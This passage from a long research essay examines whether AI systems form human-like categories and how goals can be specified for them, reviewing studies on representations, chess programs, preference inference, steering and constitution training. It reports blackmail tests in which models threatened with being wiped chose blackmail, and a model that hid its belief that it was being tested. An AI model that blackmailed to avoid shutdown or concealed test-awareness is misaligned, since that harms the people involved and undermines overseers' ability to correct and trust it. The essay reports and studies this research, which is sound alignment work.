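The best reply is that no real system could run the quantum model. Participants in the discussion accept this and treat the example as a worst case. A system with limited memory and time has to summarise, and natural latents are good summaries. But its limits may differ from ours. A comment on *The Plan − 2025 Update* observes that people can't explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because the explanation would involve too many interacting causes for a person to follow. A system that could follow more of them might find useful categories where we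 have only a measured freezing point. It might use these alongside ours, or it might no longer need some of ours.

Another critic argues that an AI whose ontology had nothing in common with ours couldn't read our science either. It would have to rediscover physics through slow experiments, giving people plenty of time to unplug it. If it understands our books about electrons, it can probably understand what we write about our values too. Like Davidson's argument, this counts against a complete mismatch but not a partial one.

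In his reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky expects an AI's categories to match human ones only partly. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects more divergence in categories related to action, and the most in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings. In his example, an AI that doesn't experience effort might have no category for "easy to understand", and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. He thinks human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, are both heavily reflective.

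Wentworth replied a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do, and was surprised that anyone would expect it to. But he argued, without being confident, that "easy *for a human* to understand" might still be a natural category for any system that has to predict humans. So the two disagree less than the quantum example suggests. Both expect an AI to share many of our categories of physical things, but to use categories like "easy to understand" differently from us, if it has them at all.

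Yudkowsky also suspected that most of their disagreement was about whether training can reliably direct an AI towards a goal, even when the AI has a suitable category for it. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and that he is hoping to use other methods. One is to find the part of a network that searches for ways to reach a goal, and give it a different goal. For this to work, the network would already need to contain the right category in a form that people could find.

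## How close are the categories of trained networks to human ones?

Theory can suggest which categories would help a system predict well, but we need experiments to find out which ones actual networks have formed. Researchers have compared networks with people on everyday objects, word meanings, and chess. How similar networks and people look depends partly on the measure.

### Choices, similarity tables and probes

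One way to compare human and network categories is to ask which of three things is the odd one out. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Someone who picks the flamingo has treated the suit and the car as the most similar pair. A single choice reveals little, but many choices show how a person sorts things, without anyone having to define a category. Researchers can ask a language model the same question in words, or a multimodal model with pictures.

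A collection of 1,854 objects contains just over a billion possible sets of three, more than anyone could ask about. So researchers give every object a score of zero or more on a few dozen dimensions, and adjust the scores until they predict the choices as well as possible. They then look at the highest-scoring objects on each dimension and try to name what they have in common.

No model could agree with everyone, because people disagree with one another. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), participants chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and agreed with one another 75% of the time on average. Choices also show only how a model behaves, and a language model might make the same choice as people because it has learned what they would choose.

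Other methods use the long list of numbers that each input produces inside a network. Comparing two networks' lists entry by entry makes no sense. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that training the same network twice on the same data from different random starts gives "cat" two quite different lists. However, "cat" stays just as close to "kitten", "truck" and everything else. Researchers therefore calculate the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network, and then compare the two tables of similarities.

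Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), use the whole table of similarities between inputs. Others, such as mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, use only each input's closest neighbours. This measure finds the k inputs closest to a given one in each network and calculates the fraction that appear on both lists. If seven of the ten pictures closest to a picture of a fern are the same in both networks, the overlap for that picture is 0.7. The final score is the average over all inputs. These measures work on any two systems that respond to the same inputs, including brains, but they don't show whether a system uses the similarities when it acts.

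The third method uses probes to read a concept from the network's internal activity. A probe may succeed for reasons unrelated to what the network learned, such as the concept already being easy to read from the input. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, therefore also ran their probes on the raw input, on an untrained network and with random labels. They note that even a successful probe shows only a correlation. Testing whether the network uses the concept requires changing the activity and seeing whether the output changes. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, since the network may hold the information in a form that the probe can't read.

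### Objects and words

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, June 2025) reports the largest comparison with human choices. According to Ramidi and Scharp, Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects from ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. The human data came from 12,340 people, who made another 4.7 million judgements about photographs of the objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

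*Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2025) reports 66 dimensions behind the models' choices, most of them easy to interpret. Some described kinds of thing, such as "animal-related", and others described visual features, such as "fine-grained pattern". The dimensions corresponded closely to those behind people's choices, and to activity in brain regions that respond to particular categories, such as faces or places. The multimodal models matched people's choices more closely than the other models did.

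This is good evidence that models have counterparts of many everyday categories, but it is less informative about evaluative ones. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists 66 dimensions behind the human judgements, including "valuable or precious", "decay-related or grainy" and "weapon-related or danger-related". These dimensions sort objects by what they are usually like. A kitchen knife may score high on danger, but we can't tell from the score whether a particular use of the knife harms anyone.

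*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined the insides of language models as well as their answers. It used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to supply the word. LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one worked example and 89.5% after 24. The researchers then paired the description with a nonsense answer in the prompt. When this was the only example, the model copied the nonsense answer. As they added correct examples of *other* concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead, so it wasn't just looking up the description in the prompt.

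The internal activity also predicted human judgements. The similarity of the activity for two words correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how alike the words are, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers. The activity predicted 52% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 43% for FastText and 33% for guessing. This is far from complete agreement, but the people had been looking at pictures, while the model had only text.

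Xu and colleagues repeated the test on 66 other language models. Those that got more than 70% of the words right arranged the concepts in similar ways, while those below 50% differed from the good ones and from each other. The closer a model's arrangement was to LLaMA3-70B's, the better it did on a range of other language and reasoning tasks (a correlation of 0.83). We would expect this if there are far fewer ways to organise concepts well than badly. But all these models learned from human writing, so another possible explanation is that they copied the same source with varying accuracy.

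The nearest thing to a test of evaluative categories is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with existing human ratings on 18 scales. Seven scales had no sensory or bodily element, including some about emotion or how easy a thing is to imagine. The others asked how far people experience a thing through a sense such as smell, or through movements of a body part such as the torso. The study tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. It found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven non-sensory, non-bodily scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. GPT-4, the most human-like of the four models, showed no sign of lower agreement on any of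 those seven scales, but did on three of the five movement scales.

The pattern supports the enactivists' claim that categories reflect an agent's body and history, since the models had never smelled or lifted anything. It is also encouraging for goals written in human categories, because emotional ratings were among those the models reproduced best. But a model that can reproduce people's emotional ratings of the word "injury" could still misjudge which events are injuries.

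### Plato and Aristotle

In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, whatever data the networks learned from. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. Their main evidence came from giving pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better the language model, the more the similarities among its representations of the captions matched those among the vision models' representations of the pictures. If the hypothesis were true, the plant owner would have less reason to fear that a better robot would have stranger categories.

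*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this trend came from the way similarity was scored. Brbić said in *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from her university, EPFL, that they began with two networks that had never seen any data. There is no reason for a measure to score such networks as similar.

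One reason is width, the number of entries in a network's lists. Any two long lists of random numbers are somewhat similar by chance. For CKA, this chance similarity grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of inputs. The test used 1,024 picture–caption pairs, and for the widest models d was eight times that number. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours compared. With ten neighbours, that is about 0.01.

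The other reason is that deeper networks have more layers to compare. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model to compare with which layer of a language model, so researchers usually try every combination and report the best score. Two ten-layer networks offer 100 combinations and two thirty-layer networks offer 900, so the deeper pair has more chances to get a high score by luck. Capable models tend to be both wide and deep.

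To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and calculated the best score again. They did this many times and took the value τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. If s is the real score and 1 the highest possible, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose that two small models score 0.40 with a τ of 0.30, and two large ones score 0.55 with a τ of 0.48. The corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.13, so the apparent increase was due to chance.

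Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between capability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of vision models in which things are close to each other, but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Plato's pupil, who wrote about relations between things.

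Later in 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argued in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a real trend. The threshold τ comes from the best shuffled score over all layers, which may involve different layers from the best real score. For one family of language models, the correction turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, either in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that convergence of the whole arrangement remains an open question.

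*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes the relations between inputs from the exact distances between them, both among nearby inputs and across the whole arrangement. Shi and colleagues report its finding that models also converge on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links connecting all the inputs. They add that about 88% of the links two models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree result mostly repeats the local one.

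In *Back into Plato's Cave*, another study from 2026, the overlap between models' nearest neighbours collapsed when the researchers used many more pictures but still counted the same number of neighbours. This is partly because adding pictures makes the comparison finer. Among a thousand varied pictures, a fern's ten nearest neighbours may be other house plants. Among a million, they may be other ferns in similar light. Two models can agree on the first list but not on the second. A robot that has to tell a healthy fern from a slightly sick one needs the finer kind of agreement.

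Ramidi and Scharp accept that different networks' representations share a good deal of structure. One of their examples is a program that matched kinds of picture to words without ever seeing a picture and a word together. With ten categories, it was right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. But they don't think this establishes the Platonic view that the networks have found the fundamental structure of reality. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, using human brains in environments found on Earth, and that could explain the shared structure. If so, a household robot that learns from human data may well share its owner's categories, but an agent that learns entirely by itself might not.

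### Human concepts in chess programs

Chess offers a way to test this because a program can learn to play without seeing any human games. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from the rules by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any person. McGrath and colleagues probed its network for human concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Many were easy to detect. Typically, the probes became more accurate up to about the tenth of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off. The concepts can't have come from human games, so the game itself must make them useful. This is stronger evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis than any comparison of models that learned from human text.

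There were exceptions. As AlphaZero improved, its network's agreement with a conventional program's measure of threats first rose and then fell. The conventional value of the pieces on the board also became harder to read from the later layers. And the researchers could only probe for concepts they already had.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues got a less reassuring result from a different chess program in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). The program is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. The researchers tested six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a pawn protects a knight). Their best probe recognised these with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but by layer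 15 of 18 accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%, and guessing would give about 50%. They conclude that the representations the program uses to win games become less like human thinking in later layers.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The last layers have to produce a move, and a network may no longer need to represent an outpost once it has taken the outpost into account. Even if a human concept disappears, an alien one may not have replaced it. The probes may also be unreliable, because the researchers had few examples to train them on. One of the three types used the activity at every position in the input, while the other two used only one position. It should have done at least as well as the simpler of those two, but it did worse on every concept, probably because it had too little training data.

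The decline is not a general feature of strong chess programs either. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method to AlphaZero, using positions from the same collection of strategic exercises. They could still read the concepts with 90–92% accuracy in four layers at or near the end of the network.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested new cases, which few of these studies do. In Chess960 the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless but the strategic concepts still apply. Experts labelled 240 such positions. Every type of probe trained on ordinary chess was less accurate on these positions, for every concept. The drops in the paper's table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and most are smaller than the 10–20% given in its summary. The best type of probe was still 71% to 77% accurate on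 the new positions. What the probes had learned therefore carried over, though not completely. The program's play declined more, from grandmaster level to something closer to an amateur's.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

AlphaZero may also have concepts that people lack. Cappelen and Dever suggested that people could acquire an alien category. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues tried this with four of the world's best players.

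The first step was to find the concepts. When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's activity along which the preferred continuation scored higher than the rejected ones at every step. If z⁺ is the activity in a position from the preferred line and z⁻ the activity at the same point of a rejected one, they looked for a list of numbers v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

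v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The researchers kept one of these directions only if an earlier version of AlphaZero, trained on positions that illustrated it, got better at other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the directions. The researchers then dropped any that they could describe at least as well using the activity from human games as using the activity from AlphaZero's own games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

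Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles. Nobody explained the concepts in words. The share of moves that matched AlphaZero's rose from 0% to 42% for the first player, from 33% to 58% for the second, from 25% to 42% for the third and from 38% to 44% for the fourth.

These are small numbers. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have solved only one more puzzle than before. Together, the four would have gone from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, and the researchers acknowledge that the difficulty varied, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier positions.

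The players' comments make it more plausible that they learned something. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square from which a pawn will chase it away. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king, which several moves later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster had chosen the natural developing move, but understood the idea after seeing the solution. The same player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it. With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a later puzzle.

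Schut and colleagues describe AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas as new combinations of known concepts, unlike grue or the map-maker's symbols, applied where human principles would advise against it. For example, AlphaZero gives less weight to the safety of its king. People may be able to learn categories like these from a few good examples. The experiment is weaker evidence about stranger categories, because the researchers deliberately chose concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another version of AlphaZero. Someone could also match AlphaZero's moves without having its category, just as the plant owner could learn to predict most of the robot's red flashes without having the robot's category.

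### Noticing that a category is missing

The grandmasters could see that AlphaZero chose a different move. A category that people lack is harder to notice when a network gives the answers they expect. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) looks for contradictions that such a category would leave among the categories people already have.

In one thought experiment, someone believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two distances, to the North Pole and to the South Pole. The navigator expects one distance to increase whenever the other decreases. But a traveller who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles. The navigator has no concept of depth, so the two familiar concepts seem to contradict each other.

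Something similar can happen with plants. The owner knows that dry soil and drooping leaves go together. The robot has a feature for root rot, which goes with drooping leaves but with *wet* soil. Let Z be the similarity between the two known concepts, and S₁ and S₂ the similarity of each to the robot's feature. There is frustration if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

Here Z is positive, but S₁ × S₂ is negative because the feature is opposed to dry soil and aligned with drooping. The similarity measure gives more weight to differences that affect the network's answer. Ordinary geometric similarity didn't reliably detect the frustration.

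Missing concepts also make a model less accurate if it has to reason in human terms. Parisini and colleagues trained models that first estimate the known concepts and then use only these to answer. In a simplified mathematical setting, the best possible accuracy of such a model is

½ + (1/π) · arctan √(A / B)

where A measures how much of the answer the known concepts can account for, and B what they leave out, including noise. If A is 3 and B is 1, accuracy can reach 83%. If the hidden concept pulls against the known ones and reduces A to 1, it can only reach 75%. In 600 simulated datasets, frustration did lower the accuracy of these models, while networks that were free to use any features did about as well when the hidden concept opposed the known ones as when it reinforced them.

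The researchers then tried two real tasks. In one, a model had to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, using how positive and how negative the wording was. The hidden concept was the strength of the sentiment, which is related to both. In the other, a model had to tell gulls from terns in photographs. In both tasks, frustration fell when the researchers added the hidden concept to the model's list, though the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). They had also chosen the hidden concept themselves, so the experiment shows only that the measure responds to a gap they knew about, not that it can find one nobody has thought of.

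A network could also lack some human categories without its features contradicting human beliefs. For example, a robot that treats green paint as health could have features consistent with everything its owner believes about leaves, light and water.

### From familiar cases to new ones

A network can score high on similarity to people and still make serious mistakes about particular things. Suppose the owner and her robot arrange 1,000 objects identically, except that she puts the plastic fern among the ornaments and the robot puts it among the real ferns, and would therefore water it. With ten neighbours per object, the overlap for the plastic fern falls from 1 to 0. About ten ornaments and ten real ferns each have one wrong neighbour out of ten, which lowers the total by roughly another 2. The average over all 1,000 objects therefore falls only from 1 to about 0.997. No published comparison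 of a network with people comes anywhere near that score.

Agreement in familiar cases is evidence that the robot will agree in similar ones. If it agrees with its owner about 1,000 plants picked at random from ordinary homes, we have good reason to trust it with the next ordinary plant. We can be fairly confident that it would disagree about fewer than 0.3% of such plants, because at a rate of 0.3%, a sample of this size would contain at least one disagreement 95% of the time.

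This reasoning no longer works once the robot has the category as its goal. Instead of choosing treatments at random, it then looks for the easiest way to make plants count as healthy. Suppose it compares 10,000 treatments, and its category is wrong about the results of 0.3% of them. Thirty treatments will then look better than they are, and one of these may well take the least effort of all, as with the painted leaves.

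There is little evidence about evaluative categories, even for familiar cases. The experiments described here used objects, words, headlines, birds and chess positions, and none tested whether a network sorts new cases of harm or dishonesty as people do. Ratings of the word "harm" can't show this. A better test would use events that people have already judged and that differ from the usual examples, such as a hospital reducing its recorded injuries by turning patients away. Researchers could then check whether the network groups each event with other harms or with successful treatments.

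## How can a goal be specified for an agent with categories of its own?

The plant robot's owner can't write her goal as a utility function over a fixed list of states, because the robot has its own list and may revise it. She and the robot's developers can still convey what she wants in several ways. The robot can infer it from what she does. Developers can look inside the robot for a state that tracks plant health and direct its behaviour towards that state. They can also train it on written principles and the reasons behind them, or give it a provisional goal and let people correct it. All four methods can be combined, and the table gives a rough comparison.

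| Way of conveying the goal | Counterpart | Match | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference from behaviour | only if the category is among the robot's candidates | as good as the situations in which people were observed | yes, if the robot pursues whatever it infers |
| An internal state | yes, the state already exists | needs separate tests | only if engineers can connect the state to the robot's choices |
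| Principles and reasons | usually there already in a language model | better than with examples alone, but uncertain in new cases | this is mainly what the training changes |
| Correction | developers can add one after a complaint | improves where people notice errors | yes, as long as the robot accepts correction |

### Inferring the goal from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches a person's behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it. The usual method assumes that the person plans fairly well and has an accurate picture of her situation, but people often don't. Rane and colleagues point out that a driver who starts to merge into a car in her blind spot has no desire to hit it.

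In their model, the observer infers the person's picture of the situation together with her rewards:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Here ζ is the path she took, R is a candidate set of rewards, and T̃ is a candidate for what she thinks each of her actions would lead to. The first factor on the right is the probability that someone with those rewards and beliefs would take this path. The second is how plausible that combination was before the path was observed. The usual method assumes that T̃ matches what her actions would actually lead to, and infers only R.

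Suppose the robot sees its owner walk round a garden wall that has a gap in it. She may dislike the gap, which is muddy, or she may never have noticed it. Let the prior probability that she dislikes it be 0.5. She takes the detour with probability 0.9 if she dislikes the gap or hasn't noticed it, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. A robot that assumes she noticed the gap calculates

P(dislike | detour) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

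A more careful robot gives even odds that she didn't notice it, whatever her tastes. An owner who doesn't mind mud then takes the detour with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so

P(dislike | detour) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

More walks of the same kind make the difference larger. After three detours, the robot that assumes she knows about the gap is 99.9% sure that she dislikes it. The careful robot, if it assumes that she either knew about the gap all along or never did, is only about 67% sure, and more detours will never take it past two thirds. To learn more, it has to see her somewhere else, perhaps at a muddy gap that nobody could miss, or tell her about this one.

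Rane and colleagues tested the model in small mazes, where a simulated walker heads for a pink or a yellow square, with square blocks in the way. Some blocks contain passable notches in a lighter colour, but not all walkers notice them, and those that don't treat every block as solid. In the hardest case, the walker prefers pink but doesn't notice the notches. It can reach pink without them in only one of three mazes, so it goes to yellow in the other two. The usual method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink, and it did about as well as the usual method in the other cases.

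A hundred people then judged the same paths. At least 98% inferred the walker's preference correctly in the three easier cases, and 70% did in the hard one. So most people can allow for what somebody else may have missed. However, the instructions told them that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, so we don't know how many would have thought of this themselves. People's answers correlated more closely with the joint method's than with the usual method's (0.970 against 0.757), but each correlation is based on only four cases.

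The paper also gives an upper limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring the person's picture. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the limit is γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest difference between what an action really leads to and what the person expects, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. When γ is 0.9, γ/(1 − γ)² is 90. If a walker mistakes an open gap for solid wall, the difference is 2, the maximum, so the limit is 180. But no two ways of behaving can differ in value by more than 20 here. The limit is therefore informative only when the person's picture is nearly right, and the mazes are better evidence that the problem is real.

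The same reasoning would help the plant robot. If the owner leaves an ivy full of mites next to her ferns, the robot shouldn't infer that she wants mites on the ferns. But the method can only choose among pictures already on its list. In the mazes, the researchers knew that a walker might overlook the notches, so they could produce her picture by removing the notches from the true one. The robot can't get "healthy" from its model of root fungi and sap pressure just by removing details, because the owner's category groups these things differently. Rane and colleagues accept that a hard-coded list like theirs would clearly be insufficient in real settings.

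People can be wrong about a robot as well as about the world. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes someone who asks a household robot for tea but forgets to say that she wants good leaves, and the nearest ones are poor. She also suggests a plan in which the robot climbs a ladder to fetch the good leaves, not knowing that it can't climb. She would get bad tea if the robot ignored the plan and no tea if it followed it. Instead, the robot works out what the plan would have achieved if she had been right about its abilities. The result includes both good tea and a ladder by the cupboard, so the robot asks her which of these she cares about.

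Her real goal includes everything she asked for and nothing beyond the result she expected. If the robot can bring about that whole result, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise it first asks the questions that seem most useful. It considers a feature more likely to be part of her goal if wanting that feature would explain her roundabout plan. In 25 standard planning problems with simulated users, the robot needed no questions in 13. In the other 12, it asked on average between 28% and 95% of the possible questions.

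Questions about single features work better than "Is that all?", since nobody thinks to specify that tea should contain water. But Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the user and the robot describe the world with the same features, and that the robot knows what the user believes about the world. They think existing methods could relax the assumption about features. The plant robot could ask its owner whether she minds a ladder by the shelf, but she wouldn't know how to answer if it asked whether she minds a ten per cent fall in sap pressure.

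### Pointing to a state inside the agent

Engineers could instead start from a category the robot already has. They would show it many plants, train a probe to find the pattern of activity that goes with the healthy ones, and use this pattern as the counterpart of "healthy". They could then try to change the robot's behaviour by steering, which means adding or strengthening the pattern in the network's activity while the network runs.

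In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how selective such interventions are, using several known concepts at once, including a text's sentiment, tense and grammatical voice. The features that interpretability methods extracted from the network typically responded to only one concept. But each concept was spread over many features, and steering one feature often affected many concepts, even under idealised conditions. Knowing what activates a feature is therefore not enough to predict what steering it will change. An engineer might strengthen a feature that is active only for healthy plants and find that the robot now misjudges the light in the room too.

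Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, choose individual neurons by both what makes them fire and what they contribute to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, without needing any training, but this doesn't show that either approach is selective. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model can stop acting on a category that it still has.

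Steering can also do the opposite of what the owner wants. The plant robot looks after a plant when its state H is inactive, so if engineers strengthened H, the robot would behave as though all the plants were fine and stop watering them. The engineers would have changed something like a belief when they meant to set a goal. To make plant health the goal, they would have to connect H to the part of the robot that compares plans, so that it prefers plans it predicts will activate H. This resembles Wentworth's hope of giving a network's search process a new target. But any mismatch between H and "healthy" would then have its greatest effect, because the robot would be choosing plans for how well they activate H.

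So engineers need to know what H covers before they rely on it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating a language model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model learns to describe a pattern of activity in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. It doesn't directly reward readable or faithful descriptions, but the descriptions did become more informative during training. When the researchers used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported these findings.

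Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is cautiously positive about translation. He reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that it is proving workable, whereas a complete account of a network's mechanisms has been hard to achieve. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools but doesn't yet trust them as its main protection. They are becoming more important because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A related tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. In preliminary tests, an improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, more reliably found the intermediate steps that a model used in its reasoning. This could help show whether a category affects a decision or is only present in the network.

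Translation can miss mismatches that matter for goals. Suppose H covers everything green and leafy, and the describing copy calls this "a healthy plant". The reconstructing copy began as the same network, so it may associate these words with the same state and rebuild the activity perfectly. Good reconstruction shows that the robot's two copies use the words in the same way, but the owner could still take them to mean something different. She would only discover this by testing H on something green and leafy that isn't a healthy plant, such as a plastic fern.

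### Training on principles and reasons

Developers can also write down what they want and train a language model on the text. Anthropic's constitution, for example, describes how its Claude models should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of teaching a model to follow it. They measured success with fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model learns that a company is about to wipe it and that the man in charge is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him.

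Averaged over three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then made new examples in which the model was also more likely to reason about its ethical obligations. The best set of these lowered the rate to about 3%, and roughly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. A partial rerun with equal numbers of examples gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain why the examples with more ethical reasoning worked better.

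In the most efficient training, which was quite unlike the tests, the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma and did not have to act itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of temptations, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of automated checks. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

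Models also behaved better after the researchers trained them on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but in the best case the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This training seems mainly to have changed how the models acted on a category they already had. Before the advice training, a model that chose blackmail often wrote that its plan could count as blackmail, then gave its assigned goal as the reason to go ahead. So it had a counterpart of "blackmail" and applied it correctly. After the training, a model in the same situation recognised the blackmail and rejected it for that reason.

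Giving reasons might also improve the match, because reasons can clarify what examples leave open. If the owner only shows the robot which plants to water, it may learn to water whatever is green and leafy. If she adds that plants need water because their roots take it up, that reason rules out the plastic fern, which has no roots. But the robot also has to interpret "roots" using its own categories.

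The experiments don't establish how good the match is. Blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime are obvious wrongs, and a model that avoids them may still misjudge a hospital that turns patients away to improve its records. Claude also drafted and revised the advice examples. If it had misunderstood a passage of the constitution, the next model would have learned the misunderstanding from its revisions.

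Lindsey wrote seven months later that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already seen signs of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial temptations, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had another name. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what the model itself thinks, which looks like the case of a robot that can describe its owner's idea of a healthy plant but acts on a different one.

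There is evidence on the other side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But people had already described these failures well enough to build benchmarks for them, which they can't do for a mismatch that nobody has thought of.

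Some alignment training clearly carries over to new situations, but some doesn't. Kutasov and colleagues admit they can't fully explain why their best methods work. Until someone can, developers have to test each important kind of new case. They can't assume that a model that avoids blackmail will also recognise subtler harms.

### Leaving the goal open to correction

In 2016, Stuart Russell and three colleagues used a game to model a machine that is uncertain about what people want. In the game, a person and a robot both succeed if the person gets what she wants, but only she knows what that is. The robot therefore has a reason to observe her, ask questions and accept correction. Mechergui and Sreedharan credit this work with giving the alignment problem its modern form.

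Suppose the robot is deciding whether to ask its owner before cutting an overgrown fern down to the soil. It thinks there is an 80% chance that she would be pleased, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 20% chance that she would hate the result, which would be worth −20. If it cuts without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it asks, and she stops it whenever she would hate the result, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. It should ask unless the interruption would reduce that value by more than 4.

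This assumes that she understands the question. Suppose the robot describes its plan in terms that she takes differently, and she therefore approves a share q of the plans she would hate. Asking is then worth

8 − 4q

If she can never tell the bad plans from the good ones, q is 1, and asking is no better than cutting without asking. The robot must also include the right goal among the possibilities it considers. A robot that is unsure whether she wants green leaves or fast growth can learn which fits her behaviour better, but it will never arrive at "healthy" if that isn't one of its candidates.

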